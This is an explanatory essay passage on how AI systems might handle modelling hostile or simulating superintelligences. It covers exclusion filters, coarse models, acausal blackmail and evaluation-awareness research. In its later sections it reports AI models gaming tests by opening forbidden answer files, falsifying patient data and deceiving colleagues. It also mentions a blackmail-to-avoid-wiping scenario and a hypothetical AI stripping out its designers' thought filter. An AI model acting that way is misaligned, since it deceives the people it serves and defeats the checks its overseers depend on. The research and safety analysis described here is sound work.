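According to the article, no known task requires an AI system to think about distant superintelligences, unless the system is a "Sovereign", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that acts autonomously on the largest scale. The first systems therefore lose nothing important if their designers can ensure that they do "not think about aliens, period". The article acknowledges that a capable system would naturally start thinking about aliens on its own. It might do so when considering the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe. A system too simple to model a dangerous mind, or to reason as FDT requires, is in little danger from these thoughts.

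The table shows how well three of the policies would protect a system if they worked as intended. It leaves out deference because deference passes the dangers on to another reasoner.

| Danger | Exclusion | Coarse model | Full model, threats given no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile mind inside the system | Prevents it | Prevents it | Does not help |
| Coerced beliefs | Prevents them | May not help | Does not help |
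| Blackmail | Prevents it | Makes it harder | Prevents the system from giving in |
| Harm to simulated minds | Prevents it | Prevents it | Does not help |

A coarse model of an adversary has too little detail to be a mind, so it can neither escape nor suffer. But using one may not prevent coerced beliefs, because Matolcsi's machine went wrong with only rough guesses about who might be simulating it. Ignoring threats does not help either, because the system would regard the coerced beliefs as facts about its surroundings.

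### Christiano's replies

Paul Christiano replied in comments on Arbital, where he wrote of the hostile mind inside the system, "I find this concern really unconcerning." He thought the danger would arise only if speculating about aliens were a far better way of developing a powerful AI than anything people were already doing. That would mean AI development on Earth was extremely slow, and he thought any plan that relied on slow development would fail for other reasons.

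Christiano also expected a system with that much computing power to think about how it thinks. Its safety would then depend on whether it could judge its own robustness accurately, for example by recognising which lines of thought it could not handle. Developers have to solve that problem anyway. Finally, he argued that if supporters of AI safety research keep raising worries that sound crazy and turn out to be crazy, people will dismiss them when they raise a strange worry that is real.

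Yudkowsky answered that he was thinking of a powerful system deliberately given goals that restrain it. Suppose it has 100 units of thinking power but is designed to use only 5 of them to get its way. If it runs a hostile mind with 20 units and no such restraint, that smaller mind could be more dangerous than the system running it. He agreed that he would not raise this danger first with people who already found the subject hard to take seriously.

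Yudkowsky's answer explains how a weaker mind could threaten a stronger one that contains it, but not why the stronger one would model its enemy in enough detail to create a working mind. Predicting something doesn't require reproducing it, and most forecasts of what an opponent will do are much cruder than a copy of the opponent.

Christiano thought exclusion itself was "pretty futile". His best argument is that humans can already imagine these scenarios and a sophisticated AI system could too. A system that learns from text on the internet will probably have read about Roko's basilisk, and perhaps about the plan to stop it from thinking about such things.

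He was more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the harm, such as having people correct the system's mistakes. But he warned that every part of the system that makes predictions could make the same mistake at once, and that this could last until somebody intervened. He thought engineers also needed to guard against such errors for more ordinary reasons.

Arbital proposes a compatible safeguard, which is to avoid designs where the system's beliefs about its surroundings are enough to cause a catastrophe. For example, a stop button that acts directly on the system's input would work whether the system thought a programmer or an alien simulator had pressed it. Like storing hashes instead of passwords, this protects people without anyone having to predict the attacker. The article also expresses hope for alarms that would go off when a system starts to imagine distant superintelligences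 planning to hack it.

### A filter must recognise what it excludes

The article *Epistemic exclusion* defines the term as a hypothetical limitation that stops an AI system from modelling some part of reality, or allows only a restricted kind of model that cannot be fully accurate. It says nobody has investigated how to build such a limitation that a system able to reflect on itself would want to keep.

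Refusing to model an adversary is difficult because facts are connected. The article discusses how to make a system that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. Suppose you grow tomatoes there under lamps. The system observes that your electricity bill has doubled, your kitchen floor is warm and you have started giving tomatoes to your neighbours. To predict next month's bill, it may create a "floor factor" that rises whenever you buy lamps. The floor factor then serves as a model of the basement, even though nothing in the system is labelled as one.

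For example, to keep a mathematician from finding out whether 333 is prime, you would have to stop her from multiplying 3 by 111 or adding up the digits, because a number whose digits add up to nine is divisible by nine.

A system forbidden to model superintelligences could study "the most probable cause of my sensor readings" and reach the same conclusions as if it had modelled one. To catch this, a filter needs a description good enough to recognize the forbidden reasoning whatever form it takes. People who try to suppress a thought have a similar difficulty, since they have to keep checking for it. A computer has the advantage that a separate program can do the checking.

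However, a filter may not have to be perfect. According to the article, an exclusion made for practical reasons could allow some knowledge of the forbidden subject and some loss of accuracy elsewhere. One of its examples is an AI system that models human minds only in a tightly restricted way, which would make it less able to manipulate its programmers. The system would still have a coarse model of people, but most practical uses of exclusion don't seem to need a stricter filter.

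An agent might remove even a working filter. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes a well-intentioned system that reads Vernor Vinge's science fiction book *True Names*, in which hackers hunt for someone whose slow replies suggest that the messages come from beyond the Earth. The system realises that it cannot be sure who its own creators are either. When it tries to think about distant superintelligences, it notices that something is blocking the thought. Its creators probably put the block there to protect it, but a superintelligence impersonating them would want a block too, so the system feels obliged to remove it.

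The post's author concludes that designers should instead make the system able to withstand such reasoning, but has no idea how to do this and concedes that there are obvious objections to generalising from a single story. One objection is that a system that suspects a superintelligence of planting the block is already thinking about superintelligences, so the exclusion had failed before the system removed it. The story is better evidence against a partial, secret exclusion, which gives a suspicious system something to suspect. Designers could tell the system about the block and the reasons for it, but then it would have at least a coarse model of the danger.

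### Postponing the thought

Daniel Kokotajlo, who described commitment races, has suggested the milder measure of treating some thoughts as information hazards and postponing them. The agent would make one cautious change to itself so that it does not yet think much about what exploitative agents might do, but keeps thinking about everything else. It could then study bargaining in general and adopt a policy with good properties before considering its opponents.

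This filter can be rough and has to work for only a limited time. But an agent needs some idea of its opponents to choose a good policy. In the game of Chicken, always driving straight was better than yielding only if fewer than about 18% of drivers had committed blindly. The agent can safely learn a general fact like the share of such drivers if nobody can influence it by making commitments of their own, which is hard to guarantee when many other agents are in the same race.

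Kokotajlo also considered an agent that thinks about its opponents freely but refuses to let them exploit it. The agent rejects any action that it judges would amount to being exploited. An opponent with a detailed simulation of the agent could search for a deal that exploits it but passes this test. Kokotajlo would therefore have the test also reject any deal found this way, which works only if the agent knows that the opponent has the simulation.

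Another participant in the discussion objected that the opponent might have committed itself for the same reason as the agent, to avoid losing bargaining power. Refusing would then lead to a fight. Kokotajlo partly agreed. Nobody can exploit a rock, or an agent that never gives in to threats, but an opponent can still damage either.

Both participants favoured leaving much of the problem to more capable AI systems. One wanted people to concentrate on putting something like safe Pareto improvements in place first, so that bargaining mistakes would do less harm. But a critic of this plan pointed out that AI systems that learn bargaining from people, or defer to them, may be no better at it than people are. Governments often negotiate with terrorists, and many people give in to bluffs.

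Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. An agent that reasons badly about kidnappers can be safe if an institution deals with them. The critic doubted that this would carry over to advanced AI, because today's exploiters have to keep their victims alive and prevent them from rebelling, while a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

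### A cost-benefit illustration

The following rule is a simplified illustration, with invented figures. A bounded agent should model an adversary in detail when

B > C + L,

where B is the expected benefit of preparing, after paying for the preparations, C is the cost of the thinking, and L is the expected loss from becoming a better target. Suppose that detailed thought about any adversary takes the shopkeeper two hours a year, which are worth $60 to him.

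He starts with burglars. He has a 5% chance of being burgled each year, and a burglary would cost him $6,000. By thinking about how burglars get in, he finds that a better lock, at $40 a year, would reduce the chance to 2%. The lock would save him an expected $180 a year, or $140 after subtracting its price. Burglars don't know that he has thought about them, so he is no more attractive a target than before.

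Studying the extortionists, by contrast, costs him more than it saves. If he never thinks about them, he refuses to pay out of habit. They target him by mistake once every five years and break a $900 window, which costs him $180 a year on average. If he studies them and pays $300 whenever that is cheaper, he saves $600 on each of those visits, or $120 a year. But they hear that he pays and start coming twice a year, and the 1.8 extra visits a year cost him $540.

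He could also study the extortionists and still never pay them. He might learn how they break windows, then cover his own with protective film for $30 a year, which limits the damage to $300. This saves him $90 a year after the cost of the film, and the extortionists come no more often than before.

Lastly, he considers a blackmailer who exists only in thought, so preparing for the threat prevents no harm. But there is perhaps a 1% chance that preparing will frighten him into giving away $5,000 to satisfy the blackmailer, an expected loss of $50.

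| Adversary | Benefit of preparing | Cost of thinking | Loss from becoming a better target | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | $140 | $60 | $0 | +$80 |
| Extortionist, if he pays when it is cheaper | $120 | $60 | $540 | −$480 |
| Extortionist, if he never pays | $90 | $60 | $0 | +$30 |
| Blackmailer who exists only in thought | $0 | $60 | $50 | −$110 |

Studying the extortionists is a bad idea if the shopkeeper lets their threats influence him and a mildly good one if he doesn't. Even if he ignores them, the result depends on what they think he will do. If his questions around the district make them think he might pay, and they visit twice as often, he loses another $60 a year and would have been better off not asking.

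The shopkeeper might give the imagined blackmailer one chance in a billion of being real and able to do $1 million of harm. This adds at most a tenth of a cent to the benefit of preparing. A large enough imagined harm would reverse the answer, as it does for the victim of Pascal's mugging, so the rule is useful only to an agent that can limit such claims.

The shopkeeper also has to think a little about each adversary to fill in the table. He can limit this thinking by considering kinds of adversary rather than individuals, and by first asking whether there is any sign that one exists. A broken window next door justifies spending two hours thinking about extortionists. If he has only imagined a blackmailer, he will find no such sign and can stop after the first question.

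### AI models that suspect a hidden tester

Experimenters cannot arrange for an AI system to meet a distant superintelligence, but they can study models that suspect someone is secretly testing them. Such a model has to infer that somebody may have arranged its surroundings for a purpose, much as it would with a simulator, although the tester is often real and seldom an enemy.

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). The model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model wrongly accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it had live information. Angleton might have explained away the live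 information too, but Gemini stopped making the accusation once it had evidence that did not come only from Karpathy.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the model showing similar suspicions in the company's own tests. When an email's timestamp was two hours later than expected, the model guessed that this was a simulation artifact and carried on. In a training task that seemed contradictory or impossible, it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". Google looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming because it recognised that it was being tested, and found none.

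Telling a model that it is not being tested does not remove its suspicion. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models were told that they were dealing with real users, but their estimates of the probability of a test still ranged from 15% to 55%. A model may also detect the difference between a test and ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the classifier identified the test more than 70% of the time in every model. The two kinds of prompt may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the models consciously suspected anything, but it is a reason to doubt that an instruction, or a filter that checks only a model's output, could keep the model from representing a hidden observer.

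The effect of suspicion on behaviour depends on what the model thinks the observer wants. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it believes that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind reported both kinds of behaviour in Gemini. Its researchers used three sets of tests. In the first, the model had 15 tries to guess a number from 1 to 1,024, using hints that were wrong 30% of the time. It could cheat by opening the answer file, against its instructions. The second contained 40 workplace tasks, such as completing a clinic's patient records when some of the data did not exist. In the third, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped.

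An automated judge checked whether Gemini's reasoning clearly treated the setting as contrived. In runs where it did, Gemini behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It did so less often when its reasoning treated the setting as a trap or a safety test, and more often when it treated the setting as a puzzle or a role in a simulation. In one run, Gemini identified "a classic AI ethics test", but still falsified the data and called the task "an incredibly clever puzzle".

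Google DeepMind had no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour. A model inclined to cheat may be more likely to describe its situation as a puzzle. The judge also counted only suspicions that the model wrote down. The other two models compared, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reliably refused to act unethically in the same tests, so the pattern may not apply to every model.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, November 2026) found little difference between AI agents that suspected a test and those that did not. The study simulated a company in which agents had to assign their employees to two tasks. Two employees, Alice and Carol, both privately refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them. One of them had to work with him, and the agents had instructions not to reveal what their employees had said in private. When a colleague's agent pressed them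 for reasons, most of Alice's and Carol's agents made false or misleading statements.

Of the 41 agents that suspected a test, 34 deceived their colleagues (83%), compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no suspicion (74%). Most of the suspicious agents used one of two DeepSeek models, which deceived at similar rates whether or not they suspected a test. Taraz and colleagues say that the data rule out a large effect but not a modest one. A simple calculation from their figures puts the true deception rate among suspicious agents between about 6 percentage points lower and 23 points higher than the rate among the others. Suspicion is therefore unlikely to have made these agents much more honest, but it could have made them noticeably less honest.

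The same agents also formed suspicions about each other, some of which were useful. In one run, Alice's agent guessed that Carol might be avoiding Bob too. It began to treat her as a possible ally instead of an opponent, so it stopped pressing her to take the task and privately offered to go to their manager together.

None of these tests involved a threat from an imagined mind, so they are poor evidence about acausal blackmail. They are more relevant to coerced beliefs, because they show models interpreting their surroundings as the work of a hidden designer and sometimes acting on that interpretation. The danger is greatest when no such designer exists. Taraz and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were acting on the real internet and affecting real people.

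Matolcsi's advice to act as though one's world is real would help here. A model that assigns a 55% chance to being in a test still assigns 45% to dealing with real people. It may seriously harm those people if it treats them as fictional, and it loses little by behaving well in a test. It can follow this advice without ruling out simulations or deciding who might be running one.

### When each policy makes sense

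Excluding an adversary from an agent's model is defensible when the agent does not need to know about the adversary and has not already come across the idea. A system that plans delivery routes does not need to know about alien superintelligences, and its designers can leave them out of its data. A person who has never heard of Roko's basilisk loses nothing by never hearing of it. Exclusion comes too late for a general-purpose AI system that has read a large part of the internet. It is also dangerous when the enemy is real, because a real enemy can do harm whether or not the victim thinks about them.

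A coarse model is better when a few general facts provide most of the protection, or when the details would give an opponent a way to influence the agent. The trucking firms that announced that their drivers could not open the locks did not need to predict what any particular robber would do. A coarse model is also the most sensible choice for a person worried about acausal blackmail. They can know roughly what the argument is and why it fails without imagining any blackmailer in detail. A coarse model is a poor choice when the defence depends on details. Investigators, for example, could not have caught Ames by knowing only that some officers betray their agencies.

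Modelling an adversary fully while giving its threats no weight suits an agent that has to defend itself against a real opponent. It works best if the opponent can predict the agent's refusal and the agent can distinguish threats from ordinary offers. Refusing may be worse than paying if the blackmailer forecasts badly or committed to the threat long ago. A bounded agent also should not be too confident that it can ignore what it knows. The shopkeeper may resolve to pay nobody, then change his mind after vividly imagining his shop burning, in which case he would have been better off with a less detailed model.

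An agent can safely defer to another reasoner about an adversary only if that reasoner is more capable, has no reason to betray the agent, and is no easier for the adversary to manipulate. The agent must also have time to wait for an answer. An AI system that suspects it is in a simulation can usually consult its programmers before doing anything drastic, although it needs a way to do so that still works if it doubts that they exist. The CIA in effect left the question of Soviet deception to Angleton's staff for twenty years, and had no good way to tell whether they understood it better than anyone else.
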